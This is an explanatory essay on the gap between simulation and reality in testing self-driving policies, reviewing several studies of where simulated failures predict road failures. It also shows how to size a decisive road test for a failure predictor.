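*CorrectAD* takes its layouts from scenes already in the training data. If those scenes contain no ambulances, a developer could ask the video model to replace a van with one. But the recorded driver had no reason to pull over for the van, so someone would also have to supply the right path.

Even perfect ambulance videos wouldn't let a policy treat ambulances and white vans differently if both produce the same observation. Suppose one in 500 of these vehicles is an ambulance, blocking it costs 1,000 questions, and pulling over needlessly for a van costs 20. These are the costs over 10,000 encounters:

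| Response to every big white vehicle | Ambulances blocked | Needless stops | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 20 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Pull over | 0 | 9,980 | 199,600 |
| Pull over half the time, at random | 10 | 4,990 | 109,800 |
| Ask a person | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

The third row shows a danger of targeted data. If developers add generated ambulances until they are as common as vans, a policy trained by imitation learns to give each response a probability of one half. The resulting loss is more than five times the loss from leaving the policy alone.

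With these penalties, retraining can do no better than keep the original behaviour, including its 20 errors. Asking a person halves the penalty if the person recognises the ambulance and answers in time. Adding a sensor that detects sirens and retraining the policy to use it could remove both the errors and the questions.

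## Whether failures predicted in simulation occur on the road

Developers who retrain a policy, add a sensor or set up requests for help need to know where the policy fails, and they learn this mostly from simulation. But a simulator can be too easy to expose a real failure, or it can produce failures that never happen in reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls these problems "false confidence" and "false alarms". It reviews 235 studies of the mismatch between simulation and reality. Only 61 measured more than one of the following: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Most of the studies therefore can't show whether an unrealistic image leads to a missed crash.

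Comparing failures in simulation with failures on the road involves three separate questions: whether the policy fails in the same situations, whether it fails in the same way, and whether a predictor trained on simulated failures still gives a warning. Suppose a policy hits a pedestrian at a crossing both in a simulator and on a test track. In the simulator it brakes too late, while on the track glare hides the pedestrian and it never brakes. The policy fails differently in the same situation, so a predictor that had learned the signs of late braking would give no warning on the track.

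### Small cars on matching tracks

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) mainly tested whether failures occur in the same situations in simulation and on a physical track. They used a one-sixteenth-scale self-driving car, an 11-metre track, and simulated copies of both. They trained each of three steering network designs twice, once on 30 laps of the simulated track and once on 30 laps of the physical one. All six networks then drove 50 laps without leaving the road.

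Next, the researchers degraded the camera images with 19 kinds of fault, each at five strengths. Each network drove one simulated and one physical lap with each fault at each strength, which gave 285 pairs of laps. The networks left the road at least briefly in 197 of the simulated laps and 206 of the physical ones. Those totals are close, but the results within individual pairs often differed. The researchers scored each lap from 0 (no failure) to 15 (leaving the track for good in the first sector), and the two scores matched in only 58% of the pairs. The physical lap was worse in 27% and the simulated lap in 15%.

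The totals also don't show the large differences between kinds of fault. This table gives the number of laps in which the car left the track and couldn't get back.

| Fault in the camera image | Pairs of laps | Left for good, simulator | Left for good, physical track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 39 | 41 |
| Blur | 75 | 36 | 57 |
| Weather effects | 60 | 50 | 49 |
| Brightness, contrast, saturation | 45 | 21 | 36 |
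| Low resolution | 45 | 6 | 8 |

Simulation predicted real-world performance about correctly under noise but greatly overestimated it under blur and lighting changes. The results for weather matched closely, but this is weak evidence about real fog or snow because the researchers added the weather digitally in both settings.

Simulation overpredicted failures under deliberate attacks, in which a faint pattern added to every image pushes the steering to one side. The attacks caused failures in 32 of 36 simulated laps and 22 of 36 physical ones. One network failed 8 of its 12 attacked laps in simulation and none on the track.

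The experiment used different networks in the simulator and on the physical track, so it shows whether two similarly built policies fail alike, but not whether a single policy's failures in simulation recur on the track. It also included only one lap per setting in each environment, so some of the mismatched pairs might have differed even if both laps had taken place on the same track.

### A hesitating pedestrian at full scale

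A year earlier, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked the same question in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, using a full-size car at a test site in California. They built a detailed copy of the site in a simulator and ran the same driving software in the simulator and on the car. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian dummy steps into the road, pauses and walks on. They varied when the dummy set off, how far it got before pausing and how long it paused. They sorted the variations into safe and unsafe in simulation, then ran some of each at the test site.

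Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and one ended with the car hitting the dummy. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were safe on the track. Cases that were unsafe in simulation were therefore about nine times as likely to be unsafe on the track as cases that were safe in simulation.

Even if 93.3% of the situations a simulator passes are safe in reality, it could miss most real failures in ordinary driving, where safe situations far outnumber unsafe ones. Suppose a simulator flags 100 of 100,000 situations as unsafe, and the same rates apply. About 63 of the flagged situations would be unsafe in reality, but so would about 6,700 of the 99,900 it passed. In ordinary driving, far fewer than 6.7% of the passed situations would be unsafe, since the tested cases all came from one difficult crossing. But for the simulator to flag at least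 half of the real failures, no more than about one in 1,600 passed situations could be unsafe.

### From CARLA to a van in Wisconsin

*Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan et al., 2026) moved two driving policies, VLM-RL and DriveVLM-RL, from the CARLA simulator to a full-size electric van without training them on real driving. Both policies had learned from a reward that depended partly on an AI model's judgment of the scene. For VLM-RL, that model compared single images with short descriptions of a clear road and a collision. DriveVLM-RL added a second model that reasoned about hazards over several frames. In the van, software turned the view from one front camera into the kind of overhead map the policies had used in training.

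| | VLM-RL | DriveVLM-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator: completed the route | 6 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Simulator: collided | 8 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Simulator: ran a red light | 16 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Van: followed a car | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Van: got past an obstacle | 5 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Van: handled a stop sign | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

The success rates can't be compared directly because the simulated routes were 3 km long, with dense traffic and traffic lights, while the van did one short task at a time at no more than 15 km/h. The policies ranked in the same order on the road as in simulation, but in simulation they differed by only two completed routes, which could easily be chance.

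The simulated failure counts did little to predict the worst result on the road. The safety driver had to intervene in 16 of VLM-RL's 20 approaches to the stop sign, compared with 4 of DriveVLM-RL's. In the simulator, no run of either policy had ended because of a stop sign. The most common simulated failure was running a red light, which none of the van's three tasks tested. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the policies fail in the same situations in simulation and on the road, even though they transferred well enough to drive a van.

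Another simulated test suggests that a route's difficulty can matter more than whether the route is real or simulated. Huang and colleagues ran DriveVLM-RL in four CARLA towns that it hadn't trained in, and it completed at most 10% of its routes, with or without the changes they made for the van. It did far better on the simple tasks on real streets.

### Why the same policy fails differently

Comparing full simulation with reality can't show which part of the simulator caused a difference. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) added two intermediate setups with a small car. In one, the physical car moved around a room but received simulated images. In the other, it received real images with virtual obstacles drawn into them.

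In the experiments, serious failures often took a different form from one setting to the next, and differences in what the car sensed mattered more than differences in how it responded to commands. Tests that combined real images with virtual obstacles came closest to fully real driving. These results suggest that a developer who can make only one part of a test real should choose the camera images.

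Camera images can also cause errors when a model is moved from one real car to another. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applied publicly released driving models to recordings from new vehicles. On a car with five cameras, one detector scored 0.041 out of 1 for finding vehicles. The new cameras were about 20 cm higher than those used in training and had a wider view. They also recorded ten frames a second, while the detector had been trained to update its memory twice a second. Correcting for these differences without retraining raised the score to 0.420. With another detector, the faster frame rate alone made parked vehicles appear to move at 0.41 m/s.

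A policy could crash on the road because its detector misses most of the vehicles around it. Simulated tests that give the policy perfect vehicle positions would never produce that failure.

Zhu and colleagues also found that a planner can get worse at driving while its score on recordings improves. They started with a released planner, trained it to imitate human driving in the new area, and then tried two kinds of reinforcement learning. The table's success and collision results come from closed-loop tests.

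| Training of the planner | Score on recordings | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| Imitation, then reward for the whole planned path | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
| Imitation, then reward for repeated short steps | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% |

The car follows only the first half second of each plan before it makes a new one. In the third row, the planner began each plan about 0.7 m/s faster than the car was going. This initial error barely changes the score of a whole path, but the car repeats it with every new plan and keeps gaining speed. The reward in the last row came from following many consecutive short steps, so the planner lost points for speeding up.

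These closed-loop tests covered 90 four-second events in a world model, so they don't show how the planner would perform on the road. The researchers checked the world model for obvious faults. When they replayed the human driver's path in it, all 90 events ended safely, and the planner made the same decision to stop or go on generated and real images 99% of the time.

### World models that get the failure wrong

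A world model can correctly predict how often a policy fails but not how it fails. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with robots that handle objects, so its results apply to driving only by analogy. It ran five policies on 20 two-armed tasks in a conventional simulator, then in seven world models, and compared the failures.

Policies' success rates in the best world model had a correlation of 0.60 with their success rates in the simulator. For the stage of the task at which each policy failed, the correlation was only 0.05. Repeating the runs in the simulator itself gave correlations of 0.94 for success and 0.90 for stages, so chance doesn't explain the drop. When sorting blocks by size, one policy failed in 66% of runs while grasping the smallest block and in 16% while placing a block. In one of the world models, these figures were 6% and 46%, which would have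 led a developer to work on the wrong skill.

World models also tended to miss the point at which a small change makes a task impossible. In the simulator, one policy's success at adjusting a bottle fell from 100% to 0% when the researchers turned the bottle by another 20 degrees. Only two of the seven world models predicted a drop, both of 20 percentage points, and four predicted an improvement. Across all such tests, 95% of the predicted changes were too small. A driving world model with this fault could make a policy look equally safe whether a pedestrian steps out 15 or 10 metres ahead.

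Zhang and colleagues repeated part of the study with a real humanoid robot. Six world models' estimates of how often each type of failure occurred were off by 9 to 24 percentage points on average. The model that best reproduced the differences between policies when the robot swept up trash reproduced them worst when the robot collected clothes. Each task had only four policies, so some of that reversal may be due to chance.

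### Whether a warning from simulation still works

None of these studies trained a failure predictor on simulated failures and then ran it in a real vehicle. Stocco and colleagues came closest, asking whether they could use uncertainty in the simulator to choose which physical tests to run. They measured uncertainty by dropout sampling and took 86 settings in which the simulated car had completed its lap without a failure.

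| Uncertainty in the simulator | Failed on the physical track | Didn't fail |
|---|---|---|
| High | 21 | 21 |
| Low | 4 | 40 |

Testing only the 42 settings with high uncertainty would have found 21 of the 25 physical failures, compared with about 12 for a random choice of 42 settings. The paper reports the share of missed severe failures as 5%, but that is the 4 missed failures divided by all 86 laps. The method missed 4 of the 21 severe failures, or 19%.

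This is encouraging because a signal from simulation identified failures that the simulator had not produced. However, the signal predicts the result of a whole lap before anyone drives it, and warning of a failure during a drive is harder. An alarm threshold set in simulation would probably also need to be raised for the track. Uncertainty was generally higher on the physical car than in the simulator, even without faults in the images, so the alarm would go off too often.

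In the van trials, one signal from simulation didn't carry over to the road. Huang and colleagues calculated each policy's training reward during the drive, without letting it affect the driving. As VLM-RL drove the van towards a parked car and some traffic cones, its reward hardly changed, and the safety driver had to take over. DriveVLM-RL's reward fell when the obstacle came close. Although a reward isn't a failure predictor, a developer who had used VLM-RL's reward as one would have had no warning.

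Monitors that use a policy's internal state, such as the Structured Representation Probe, may be especially sensitive to the move from simulation to the road. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, a difference in camera height changed the detectors' internal features, and a monitor trained on the old features could give wrong results on the new ones.

### Ambulances and school buses

Robotaxis have blocked emergency vehicles and passed stopped school buses. These events resemble the ambulance failure that Ramakrishnan and colleagues described, but their known causes don't support treating them as failures predicted in simulation. The Waymo car that passed a school bus had acted on a remote assistant's mistake, and the cause of the blocked road in Austin remains unclear. The published accounts of these two events don't mention training in simulation.

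To connect such an event to a simulator, investigators would need to know what the car detected, what it planned to do, and whether its simulated tests had included a similar scene. If the policy had passed a test with a similar scene, the event would be a case of false confidence. If the tests had not included one, the simulator would have made no prediction about the event.

### What a decisive road test would need

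The developer should settle the policy, the predictor, its threshold and the definition of failure before the test starts, and not change them until it ends. Zhang and colleagues took a similar precaution in their simulated tests. They chose 60 pairs of conditions between which a policy's success rate seemed to change sharply, then measured success again with new random seeds. They kept every pair, even if the change had shrunk or reversed, so that lucky results in the first round couldn't inflate the final figures.

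The predictor should also run without alerting the safety driver. An alarm may prompt the driver to take over sooner than they otherwise would, and the takeover would then count as proof that the alarm was right.

The cars have to cover unflagged driving as well. Suppose a policy has one serious failure every 100,000 km, and a predictor flags 5% of the distance and catches 75% of the failures. A million kilometres would look like this on average:

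| | Distance | Failures | Distance per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50,000 km | 7.5 | 6,700 km |
| Not flagged | 950,000 km | 2.5 | 380,000 km |

Someone who tested only the flagged driving would find a failure every 6,700 km and might conclude that the predictor works very well. But they would find the same rate if the unflagged driving contained 50 failures instead of 2.5.

The total distance depends on how precisely the testers want to know the recall. To estimate a recall of $r$ to within a margin of $m$, with 95% confidence, they need to observe about

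$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,r(1-r)}{m^2}$$

failures. For a recall of 75% and a margin of 10 percentage points, $n$ is about 72. The last column assumes 100 cars that each drive 200 km a day.

| One serious failure every | Distance needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 72,000 km | 4 days |
| 100,000 km | 7.2 million km | 1 year |
| 10 million km | 720 million km | 99 years |

A company like Waymo could manage the middle row, but a university with one van could not. Even a company would struggle to leave its policy unchanged for a year. Fatal crashes are rarer still. In their survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving just to show that a policy's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers. Measuring what share of fatal crashes were predicted would take much more driving, because it would require dozens of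 such crashes.

Showing that a predictor is better than chance takes far less driving. Random alarms covering 5% of the distance would have about a 0.1% chance of catching three or more of five failures, while a predictor with 75% recall would have a 90% chance. At one failure every 100,000 km, observing five failures would take about 500,000 km, or 25 days with the same 100 cars.

On the road, a safety driver would prevent many of the failures that the testers want to count. Someone then has to decide whether the car would have crashed without the intervention, either by judgment or by continuing the scene in a simulator. Using a simulator would make the test subject to the simulator's errors again, so the testers should report cases decided this way separately from failures that happened on the road.

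Staged tests can replace some road driving. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares testing in chosen scenarios with testing by distance driven, and finds that neither is always better. If an ambulance comes up behind a car once every 2,000 km, 60 encounters would take about 120,000 km on the road, but testers could stage them on a track in a few days. If the policy yielded all 60 times, testers could be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than about 5% of such encounters. But testers can only stage dangers they have thought of, so they would still need ordinary driving to find others, such as an unmarked police car.
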